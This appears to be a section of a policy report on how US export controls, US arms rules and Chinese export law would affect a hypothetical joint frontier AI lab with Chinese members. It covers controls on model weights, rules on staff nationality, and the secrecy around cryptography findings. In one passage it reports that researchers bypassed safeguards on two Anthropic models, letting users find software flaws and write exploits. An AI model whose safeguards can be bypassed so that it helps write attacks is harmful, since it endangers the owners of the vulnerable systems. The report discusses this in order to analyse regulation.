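The last column leaves out end-use and end-user rules.

### The control on closed weights

BIS created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and it stayed in the regulations for 22 months. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were openly published. The example lab's 50,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of Nvidia's top rating for 16-bit arithmetic, would perform that many operations in about two months, so any serious frontier model would have met the threshold.

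The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. It reasoned that model designs and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights. It required a licence to send covered weights to any user in any country.

The entry had its own foreign direct product rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, shows that the rule covered weights produced abroad in a facility that used controlled AI chips, as well as weights later fine-tuned or compressed. A model trained in Zurich on US-controlled chips would therefore have been under US control.

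An exception let organisations with headquarters in certain allied countries receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely outside the D:5 countries. France and Japan were on the list of allies, but Switzerland and China were not. The lab could therefore have used the exception to give its own model to a French institute, but it would have needed a licence to give it to a Chinese one.

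None of this was ever enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the data-centre control.

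BIS created the entry by regulation and could restore it the same way, without a vote in Congress. BIS could not take back weights that China already had, but a new control modelled on the old one would cover later versions of the model. The founding agreement should therefore specify what China receives if a licence for an update becomes impossible to get. China would have good reason to insist on receiving each model as soon as it was finished.

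### What still restricts weights

Without a control-list entry of their own, closed weights trained in Virginia are probably EAR99, and the lab could give them to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence to send China any item subject to the EAR if the sender knows it is intended, even in part, for military-intelligence use.

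The wider rule on military users, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers only items on a special list. It probably does not cover weights with no entry on the control list, so a Chinese army logistics unit might be able to receive a model that an army intelligence unit could not. In practice, the Entity List narrows that gap because it can require a licence to send a named organisation anything subject to the EAR.

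Weights trained in Zurich are probably outside all of these rules, because the special product rule for weights has nothing to apply to without 4E091. For some companies on the Entity List, however, the foreign direct product rule covers anything made in a plant that relies on US-derived equipment, not only chips. If BIS still regards a data centre as a plant, a model from Zurich could come under US control when the lab gives it to one of those companies. BIS may not read the rule that way, but the lab should check every Chinese recipient against the list before delivering anything.

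The EAR also restrict what "US persons" do, regardless of what happens to the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military intelligence to the activities that US persons may not support without a licence, and made clear that the ban applies even if the items involved are not subject to the EAR. US persons include citizens and green-card holders anywhere, US companies, and anyone physically in the United States. If the lab were in Virginia, its Chinese staff would be US persons under this rule while they worked there.

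*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in its current eCFR text, defines "support" broadly to include any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist or benefit the banned activity. The ban covers military intelligence in China and certain other countries, as well as nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, with different country limits for each. An American at the lab could not help send the Zurich model to a Chinese military-intelligence body, even if the model were free of US control. Officials would review a licence application for such help with a presumption of denial.

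### Publishing results or keeping them secret

The safest way to take information out of the EAR's scope is to publish it. Technology and software count as published once the public can get them and is free to pass them on, and posting them on an open website is enough. Some encryption software and code for making firearms are exceptions.

Suppose the lab needed a licence to show a Chinese colleague the source code of a program it wrote in Virginia. If the lab owned the program and put the code online for everyone, the colleague could read it without a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of deliberate abuse. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) nevertheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to those regulations. The lab could not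 do this with a chip maker's confidential code, because other laws cover publishing material that belongs to someone else.

Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which protects results before publication. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely in the field, provided the lab's researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The idea goes back to a 1985 presidential directive. If a team in Virginia intended to publish a new method for inspecting a model's internal workings, its Chinese members could take part from the start.

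The exclusion covers the results of the research but not controlled material used to produce them. If Nvidia lent the same team a confidential chip design, the design would stay controlled even if the team published its results openly.

A frontier lab will want to withhold some results. Its members may fear that a training method would help a competitor, or that a safety test contains instructions for making a pathogen. Once the lab decides to restrict a result, the exclusion no longer applies to it. By keeping a dangerous finding secret, the lab can therefore lose the legal freedom to discuss it with its own Chinese safety researchers, who may be best placed to fix the problem.

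Research that the lab restricts for safety reasons does not appear to qualify as fundamental research. A lawyer might argue that it does, because the definition mentions only proprietary and national security restrictions. But under another part of the same section, results are intended for publication only to the extent that researchers are free to publish them without restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows reviews before publication to protect patents or a sponsor's confidential information, and it has special terms for US federal laboratories, but it does not list ordinary safety reviews as an exception.

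A rule that a safety board must approve every paper could therefore remove the exclusion from all the lab's unpublished work, including papers the board would have approved quickly. The work would regain its protection once the board lifted the restriction, but by then the Chinese staff might have missed the months when their help was most useful. Papers released in line with a voluntary US government review might keep the exclusion, but China would be unlikely to agree to let US officials read the lab's results first.

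It would be better to sort projects before they start. The lab could let researchers on open projects publish freely and put work with foreseeable dangers into closed projects with separate access rules. Some open projects would still produce an alarming result. The lab could then decide to restrict it, and the regulations would apply from that decision onward. Chinese researchers who had already seen the result would probably have done so lawfully, but the lab might need a licence to show them the next draft.

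Secrecy currently creates few licence requirements. Losing the exclusion creates one only if the information is otherwise subject to the EAR and some rule requires a licence for China. Most secret training methods developed in Zurich are not subject to the EAR, and most of those developed in Virginia do not need a licence for China. Secret work on chips can meet both conditions. If BIS put weights or training methods on the control list, secrecy would create far more licence requirements, affecting a lab in Virginia first.

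### Four members of the lab's staff

A Chinese national, hired directly by the lab, runs experiments in Zurich. She writes training code, starts jobs on the H100s and compares the results. She needs no licence for this work, because using the chips releases no chip technology and the code she reads has probably never been subject to the EAR. Moving the machines to Virginia would make more of her files subject to the EAR, but she would probably still not need a licence. She would need one if she were on leave from an institute on the Entity List, or if her duties grew to include repairing and refurbishing the servers with the manufacturer's restricted manuals.

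Her colleague, also a Chinese national, wants to speed up training by rewriting kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication. He may read published kernels. He is probably also allowed to read those the lab wrote in Zurich, because they explain how to use a chip, not how to make one. Sharing the chip maker's confidential source code and design notes with him is more difficult, because they may contain technology for developing the chip.

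Whether the Chinese engineer can see those notes may depend on one exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves deemed exports and deemed reexports out of its China licence requirement for certain chip-making equipment and related technology. If AI-chip technology gets the same treatment, he could read the notes in Zurich without a licence under that requirement, though the lab still could not email them to Beijing. BIS writes these exclusions paragraph by paragraph, so the lab should get a written answer before it opens the files, even though it would be strange to let him study the machines that make chips but not the chips themselves. Without the exclusion, he would need to pass the substantive-contacts test or the lab would need a licence. In the meantime, the lab could give him the compiled version, which he can run but not read.

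The third employee was born in Chengdu and became a French citizen in 2019. Under the EAR she counts as French, and the lab may show her anything it could send to France without a licence. If she had kept her Chinese citizenship, the exemption for people with only A:5 nationalities would not cover her, but she would still count as French because that citizenship is more recent. But the same test would count a colleague born in Lyon as Singaporean if he became a permanent resident of Singapore, and sending advanced chips there now requires a licence. Boston College's *Key Definitions* contrast this test with the arms rules, which count every citizenship a person has held. China may also restrict what its own experts share with the lab, whatever US law allows.

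In the last case, the lab sends an American engineer to Beijing for a month to help a Chinese ministry adapt the shared model. Any controlled files on her laptop would be going to China itself, so the exemptions for foreign staff would not cover them. Even if she left those files in Zurich, she could still break the rules on US persons. Her advice is lawful if the ministry wants the model for hospital scheduling, but if she knows the work may benefit a military-intelligence body, she needs a licence, which she will almost certainly not get. Sticking to published methods would not protect her, because under the eCFR text the publication and research exclusions do not limit this restriction.

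The distinction will often be hard to draw, because a ministry can pass an improved model to another part of the government after she leaves. The ban depends on what she knows, and under the EAR knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The lab should therefore ask the ministry in writing who will use the model, and recall her if the answers stop making sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the ban to support for military users more generally, but the regulations did not include that extension in August 2026. If the bureau adopted it, she would also have to rule out the rest of the Chinese armed forces as users.

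Advising a Chinese chip factory would raise a separate problem, because US persons need a licence to deliver or service certain equipment there, even equipment that is not subject to the EAR. Individuals who work for a company with its headquarters in the United States or an allied country are exempt, unless Chinese entities own most of the company. Staff of a Swiss lab with a one-quarter Chinese share would probably be exempt, if BIS accepted that an intergovernmental lab is a company.

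US government employees on official duty may support military-intelligence users as part of a lawful government programme. An engineer on loan from the US Energy Department might qualify, but the lab's own American staff would not. A French colleague could give the ministry the same advice without breaking the US-person rules, as long as she gave it outside the United States. An American manager who knowingly assigned her to help a military-intelligence body would probably break those rules.

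## When the lab's work falls under arms-export rules

The Commerce Department's limits on what Americans may do abroad mostly concern military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The ITAR, the State Department's arms rules, also cover help with conventional weapons. If the American engineer in Beijing helped a Chinese team improve the guidance of a conventional artillery rocket, she would need approval from the State Department, whose policy is to refuse it.

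The ITAR do not cover frontier AI in general. Ordinary AI chips fall under the EAR, and so do general-purpose models if any export rules cover them. The US government took that view in June 2026, when it decided that foreigners should not have access to two of Anthropic's models.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards in a way that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce allowed some trusted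 partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use one of the models without a licence. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement altogether, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on an EAR provision about military intelligence, which lets BIS tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. The joint lab could receive such a letter, so a model that needs no licence for China one day might need one the next. If the lab had trained the model in Virginia, an order like the one Anthropic received would lock out nearly every scientist who was neither a US citizen nor a green-card holder. A model trained in Zurich would probably not be covered, because BIS can use this provision only for items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown questions whether Commerce can treat remote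 use of a model as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

### Projects that bring in the arms rules

Most entries on the US Munitions List describe what an item does or what its maker designed it for. The July 2026 text in the eCFR includes several things that a member government might ask a frontier lab to build:

- Radar that recognises targets by their structure, for example telling a tank from a car, at a resolution finer than 0.3 metres.
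- Autonomous systems that let underwater vehicles find and engage targets together.
- Command systems specially designed to network or employ certain listed weapons.
- Custom chips programmed for a defence article.

Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the intended use of an item after export does not by itself decide whether the ITAR apply to it. An H100 therefore does not become a defence article because a missile designer buys it, though the software the designer writes on it may well be one.

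The list also covers electronic equipment under development with US Defense Department funding, unless the contract specifies that it is for both civil and military use. If the United States paid its share of the lab's costs from the defence budget, a new processor designed with that money could fall under the ITAR even if everyone involved wanted it for language models. The United States could avoid this by paying through a civilian department or stating the civil purpose in the contract.

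A separate entry covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses signals from the electromagnetic spectrum. A model that the lab tuned to sort intercepted radio traffic would probably be covered. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) explains that exporters could have read a 2014 revision of this entry as leaving out some analytics software, so the department temporarily restored the older wording. It has renewed that measure repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, and the measure now runs until 30 August 2028.

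Technical data is, roughly, the information needed to design, make, repair or use a defence article. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes software directly related to defence articles. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The ITAR therefore covers a contractor's unpublished missile drawings but not a lecture on how neural networks learn.

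Those drawings would be a particular problem as training data. An American contractor would need State's approval to send them to Zurich, and the lab would need approval to show them to its Chinese staff. The status of the finished model would be unclear. If users could extract the drawings by prompting it, State could reasonably argue that the weights contained technical data. The lab should keep such files out of its training sets.

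### Helping with a weapon from public knowledge

An American can break the ITAR without sharing anything secret. The eCFR's *Defense service* (June 2026 text) defines a defence service to include helping foreign persons design, make, repair or use defence articles, with no exception for help that relies on public information. If an American at the lab used a published paper and an open-weight model to help Chinese engineers with a missile's guidance software, the ITAR would cover her help even though it would not cover the paper or the model.

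The rules can also apply when the weapon is foreign. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite that the US company Loral had built. Loral had permission to send the satellite to China for launch, but the US government later accused it of helping with the crash investigation without approval. Loral settled in 2002 and paid a penalty.

Military training is also a defence service, and it includes informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice. On a literal reading, an American who taught a Chinese army unit to write better prompts would be providing a defence service, even if no weapon were involved. The same course for a civilian ministry would ordinarily fall outside the definition.

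For years the State Department has considered changing these rules. An earlier proposal would have exempted training that used only public information. Another, published in July 2024, would have extended the definition to cover more help for foreign governments' intelligence work (State Department 2024). The June 2026 text contains neither change, so planners should work from the old definition.

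Americans could still help France or Japan with military projects if the State Department approved, usually through a technical assistance agreement. A project with Chinese participants would be much harder to approve, because every American contribution to it might also count as a service to China.

### Why the arms rules are harsher for this lab

The lab could expect case-by-case review for some of its applications under the EAR, but section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a policy of denial for China. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) applies the policy to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. State has since amended the section, most recently in September 2026, but BIS still treats China as an embargoed country. The policy also applies to defence articles from China, so China could not easily share military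 technology with American colleagues in return.

The ITAR have standing exemptions, much like the EAR's licence exceptions, but these do not help with China. According to the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the exemptions do not apply to countries listed in section 126.1 unless that section allows it.

The State Department can take a country off the list by changing its own regulation. It removed Cambodia in November 2025 through a Federal Register rule. It also ended its blanket policy of denial for Syria, according to *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy* (Hadawe, 2026). A change in regulation would not be enough for China, because Congress has also restricted arms exports there by statute.

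After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress wrote sanctions into section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, which became law in February 1990. The section suspends licences to export Munitions List items to China, with a narrow exception for some parts of civil products. The President can end a suspension without a congressional vote by reporting to Congress either that China has made progress on a programme of political reform or that ending the suspension is in the US national interest.

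People usually call the national-interest report the waiver. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton used it for satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets, and a President could try to use that precedent of waiving the sanctions for a particular civil project to help the joint lab. But the waiver would remove only the statutory bar. State would still have to make an exception to its policy of denial and approve the particular export.

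The State Department also defines nationality more broadly than Commerce does. Under the ITAR, it counts every citizenship a person holds or has held, not only the latest, as well as any current permanent residence. Commerce treats the employee from Chengdu who became French in 2019 as French, while State treats her as both French and Chinese and would still do so if she gave up her Chinese passport.

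The ITAR have an exemption for some dual and third-country nationals who work for an approved foreign recipient, with screening similar to the EAR's test for substantive contacts. It would help only if State first approved the lab as a recipient. Since China would own a quarter of the lab, State might treat a transfer to the lab as a transfer to China, in which case screening individual employees would achieve little. State has been relaxing these rules for close allies, mainly Britain and Australia, but neither belongs to the example lab.

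The ITAR also sets no minimum share of US content. A listed item stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into something else, as the eCFR sets out. Suppose a $1 million survey drone contains a US military navigation sensor worth $2,000, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The drone could not go to China without the State Department's approval unless its owner first removed the sensor. The same applies to software. If a programmer copied one controlled radar routine into the lab's shared code, the lab would have to find and remove it before Chinese staff could read that code.

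The lab would also have less control over its own applications. Foreign persons generally cannot apply for an ITAR export licence, although they can request permission to reexport something they already have. A Swiss lab would therefore need an American company or agency to apply on its behalf. The State Department may revoke an approval without notice, and its regulations exclude these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a US agency in court.

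Under these rules, even a small amount of military work creates serious problems for the lab. If the members want China to have full access, they should ban weapons projects in the founding agreement and run any such projects elsewhere.

### Could a general model be a defence article?

Even with a ban on weapons projects, the lab's work would fall under arms-export rules if a general model were classed as a defence article. A frontier model may be able to plan a cyberattack or help design a missile even though its makers intended neither.

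No entry on the Munitions List names general-purpose AI models. Many relevant entries cover only items "specially designed" for a function, and the ITAR's definition of that term can exclude software developed for general use. A Chinese general's plans for the model would not change its status, because intended use alone is not a factor.

The rule on intended use also works against the lab, because a peaceful purpose would not protect a model that met the criteria. State may designate an item that matches the performance of one already on the list. It may also add any item that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage", using Category XXI, which holds new items until State writes a proper entry for them. Both tests depend on what an item can do, so State would have a serious argument under either if a general model could find and exploit flaws in military networks better than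 purpose-built tools.

One existing entry covers software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. The entry is probably best read as covering only simulation software, because it sits among entries for military simulators and a literal reading might include even an ordinary spreadsheet. Read literally, it might also include any AI model that can run a competent war game.

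State would also have to consider how other countries control similar items before using Category XXI. If France and Japan kept treating general models as civil technology, that would count against a designation but would not prevent one.

No agency appears to have ruled publicly that a general-purpose model is a defence article. The Commerce letter of June 2026 comes closest to a ruling, and it suggests that such models are not defence articles. Commerce treated Mythos and Fable as subject to the EAR, which exclude anything that State exclusively controls. However, the letter did not bind State, and Commerce withdrew its licence requirement after 18 days.

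Under current rules, the lab's general model is probably not a defence article. The US government also has little need to classify it as one while the Commerce Department can restrict a model by letter. The risk would grow if the lab's models became much better at military tasks than anything on the US Munitions List.

The lab's American partners could ask State for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and should give a preliminary response within ten working days, but a final answer may take much longer. A ruling that the model belonged under the EAR would keep it out of the arms-export rules until State changed the list or ruled again. The members should want that ruling before they promise the weights to China, even though State might instead decide that the arms-export rules apply.

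### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Civil research can become a security matter before any agency puts it on a control list. In July 2026 Anthropic openly published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One targets HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targets a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

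Later findings got very different treatment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team in close contact with the agency. This account comes from Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, which describes a New York Times story of 3 December.

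Reports differ on whether all the companies had paused. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that this was unclear. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, and that Anthropic had been holding back since October.

The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December. In the version that Anthropic (2026) published, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new US standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The statement did not mention a request to pause.

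This was not an ITAR proceeding. The accounts describe requests from the NSA and consultation with the companies, but none mentions a State Department licence or a ruling that the findings were technical data. A weakness in civil encryption is probably not technical data, because it is not information about a weapon. It could become technical data if the lab tried to patent the discovery and the US government imposed a secrecy order, since the ITAR definition includes information under such an order. A code-breaking system that the lab built for an intelligence agency would more clearly fall under ITAR, because the Munitions List has an entry for such military and intelligence systems.

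The joint lab would have had more trouble disclosing its findings than OpenAI or Anthropic, which could take theirs to one government. If the lab's American staff told only the NSA, China would be helping to fund discoveries that it learned about last. If the lab told all four members at once, Chinese intelligence would learn about flaws in encryption that Americans still use. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, but as a member of a joint lab, China might be entitled to see such work.

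The NSA's next steps could make this worse. According to the Reuters report, it is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking research in the AI industry, and an arrangement that would give it the first look at significant findings. The lab's Chinese nationals could not realistically get US clearances, and China would be very unlikely to accept a rule that always gave the NSA the first look.

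There is a case for telling everyone anyway. In their statement, the companies endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If China would soon find the same flaws on its own, the United States would lose less by telling it early, and all the members could start replacing the weak encryption sooner. The NSA evidently values the delay more.

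Agreeing not to do code-breaking research would not fully protect the members. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do, and a responsible frontier lab has to run such tests. Before the lab tests its first model, the founding agreement should therefore say who hears about a dangerous finding, in what order and how soon.

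## Export controls and counter-measures of China and other members

Chinese law could also delay the disclosure of a dangerous finding. China requires permission to export certain listed technologies, including methods for discovering software vulnerabilities. If a Beijing institute used the lab's model to find a software flaw, it might need its government's approval before explaining the method to colleagues in Zurich.

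China has built much of its export-control system since 2020, and the system resembles the American one in many ways. China also penalises companies for obeying certain foreign controls, so a supplier to the lab may have to choose which country's law to break.

### What the Chinese export laws cover

China's Export Control Law came into force on 1 December 2020. It covers weapons, nuclear items, dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses) and technical data about any of them, according to China Justice Observer's English text, *Export Control Law of China (2020)*. Sending a controlled item out of China is an export. A Chinese citizen or organisation also exports an item by providing it to a foreign person or organisation. A commentary on JD Supra points out that this clause has no geographical limit, and Pillsbury warns that it could affect exchanges between Chinese and foreign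 colleagues in the same organisation.

Unlike the US deemed-export rules, which depend on the recipient's nationality, the Chinese clause depends on the nationality of the person who provides the information. Any of the example lab's 200 Chinese nationals could therefore be exporting when they explain controlled technology to a French colleague in Zurich. Saving a controlled file on the lab's server might also count as an export, because the lab is a foreign organisation.

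Exporters need a licence for anything on China's control lists. They also need one for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it may endanger China's national security or interests, or if the authorities notify them that it may. Beijing could use such a notice to stop a Chinese institute from sharing a model, much as the US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic by letter in June 2026.

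The fine for exporting without a licence is five to ten times the turnover from the deal. If no money changed hands, as would often be the case in a joint lab, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $74,000 to $740,000). An institute that cannot get a licence may ask for an administrative review, but the result is final, according to the text in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

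A more detailed regulation on dual-use items has applied since 1 December 2024. *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists cooperation and assistance among the transfers it covers, so a free contribution to a joint project can still need a licence. The Ministry of Commerce has 45 working days to decide on an application, not counting time for expert opinions or site visits. The deadline does not apply to cases referred to the State Council, China's cabinet.

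A Chinese institute that shared code every week would want a general licence, which lasts up to three years. But the ministry gives these to exporters with a record of exporting the same items to fairly stable customers. A new lab would probably have to start with single licences, each covering one export to one user.

Three other provisions of the regulation would matter to the lab:

- Users of a Chinese dual-use item must promise not to pass it on without the ministry's permission. The lab could not give controlled Chinese code to a French university on its own authority.
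- The ministry may apply the regulation to foreign-made items that contain specified Chinese items or that someone made with specified Chinese technology. Covington (2024) compares this to the US *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules. If the lab trained a model in Zurich with such technology, Beijing might claim a say over sending it to Washington.
- Chinese citizens and organisations may not accept an export-control inspection by a foreign government without the ministry's consent.

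The inspection rule conflicts with US practice. American officials could not check chips at a Shanghai site unless Beijing agreed. Since the rule applies to citizens as well as organisations, a Chinese manager in Zurich who let BIS examine the lab's staff-screening records might also break it.

### The catalogue of restricted technologies

China's Commerce and Science ministries also publish a catalogue of technologies that may not leave the country or may leave only with permission. The edition of July 2025 still appears to be current. In the translation by CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), 23 entries are prohibited and 109 restricted. The prohibited part is mostly irrelevant to a lab (it includes silkworm breeding and the making of calligraphy paper). The AI entries are in the restricted part, and include:

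- speech recognition and speech synthesis designed for Chinese and for minority languages
- AI interactive interfaces designed for Chinese
- translation from Chinese into foreign languages that scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a quality test
- recommendation systems that learn users' preferences through continuous training on large amounts of data.

These entries fit older products better than frontier models, but an assistant that spoke and translated Chinese well would come close to fitting several of them.

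The supercomputer entries could matter more. They restrict networking, parallel processing and software technology for machines that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. Two H100s exceed that even at 64-bit precision. Read literally, the entries cover much of what Chinese engineers know about training a model on thousands of chips, which may be the most useful knowledge China could bring to the lab. Beijing has let Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, so it evidently does not enforce the catalogue against everything the wording might cover.

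The JD Supra commentary explains that China's older technology-export rules apply to transfers out of China. A method that a Chinese engineer invents in Zurich should therefore be outside the catalogue, but it is less clear whether the catalogue covers a method she learned in Beijing and explains in Zurich.

New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, also apply the catalogue to technology that a Chinese investor licenses abroad or contributes in return for shares, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. If a Chinese state company contributed technology toward China's share of the lab, it would have to comply with these rules.

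The Chinese government could approve its own contribution, but the other members worry that it could do so item by item, after they had paid for the building.

### Rare earths and other materials

China's most ambitious claim to control goods abroad concerns rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced controls that would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China suspended the controls after trade talks with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

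| Chinese rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export Control Law | In force |
| Dual-use regulation | In force |
| Technology catalogue | July 2025 edition apparently current |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025, including those on foreign products | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Licensing of seven other rare earths since April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
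| Ban on dual-use items for US military users | In force |

The rare-earth rows are based on Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and the last two rows are based on Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

These controls would mainly cause delays and higher prices for a lab that buys finished servers. But the US suspension of its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies also expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks failed, both governments could tighten their controls at the same time, perhaps in the middle of the lab's first hardware order.

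### Keeping companies and experts at home

Beijing has also stopped AI technology from leaving through a company sale. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer began in China in 2022, then moved to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds in spring 2026, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

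Meta gave way, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy their company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that by early September the original founders were running Manus independently again.

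A Chinese company that joined the lab could not assume that a Swiss address would put its technology outside Beijing's control, since a Singaporean address did not protect Manus. Leaving the lab could also be harder than reversing a purchase. If Beijing ordered a Chinese institute to withdraw after two years, the lab could return the institute's files but could not easily remove what a trained model had learned from them.

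China also restricts travel by individuals. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. That advice was informal. Since 15 September 2026, however, a State Council decree has allowed the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

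The exit ban has no maximum length, although other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years, according to a legal commentary in the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). The commentary adds that possible harm is enough to impose it, and advises companies to approve foreign trips in advance for staff who work with controlled technology.

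This makes an ordinary family visit risky for the lab's Chinese staff. An engineer who has explained a restricted method to a Japanese colleague might fly home for the Spring Festival and be unable to return to Zurich.

China has also discouraged purchases of American chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Informal guidance like this can change quickly, so before planning a site in Shanghai, the members would need a written promise from China that the lab may import the chips Washington agrees to license.

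### Rules against obeying foreign controls

China began to build its defences against foreign sanctions and export controls in earnest in 2021. That year the Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules, which let it forbid compliance with a foreign measure, and the legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The law forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets those harmed sue. Implementing rules followed in March 2025 (Debevoise, 2026).

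The ministry issued its first formal blocking order against US measures on 2 May 2026, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. For the previous five years, the blocking rules had been mostly a threat.

The State Council had added two regulations the month before. Decree 834 protects supply chains, and Decree 835 concerns foreign laws that, in Beijing's view, reach too far abroad. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as a selective expansion of tools that China had developed since 2020. Under the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities*, Decree 835 works as follows:

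1. The Ministry of Justice examines a foreign measure and may announce that it is improper, for example because the foreign country has too little connection with the conduct it is regulating.
2. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. A Chinese citizen or organisation that has to comply may apply for an exemption.
3. Chinese citizens and organisations that suffer from compliance may sue for compensation.
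4. The government may blacklist foreigners who promote the measure or help carry it out. It can then freeze their assets in China, bar them from entering and forbid Chinese organisations to deal with them.

CMS reports that the ministry used this power in May and August 2026, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. US chip controls would be another obvious target, because they regulate what a Taiwanese factory may sell to a Swiss data centre.

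In August 2026 China forbade organisations and individuals on its territory to deal with Compliance Testing, an American laboratory, because it had helped the US communications regulator with measures against Chinese companies. An American laboratory with Chinese customers might now hesitate to do the testing that the January 2026 chip policy requires for H200s bound for China.

### A supplier caught between two laws

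Suppose a Californian supplier that earns much of its income in China sells the example lab its servers and agrees to support every team that uses them. One team consists of researchers on loan from a Beijing institute. BIS then puts the institute on the Entity List and denies the supplier a licence to keep sharing its restricted source code with the team. The supplier cuts the team off, and the institute sues in a Chinese court.

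Under US law the supplier had to refuse, and a conflicting Chinese law would have been no excuse for continuing.

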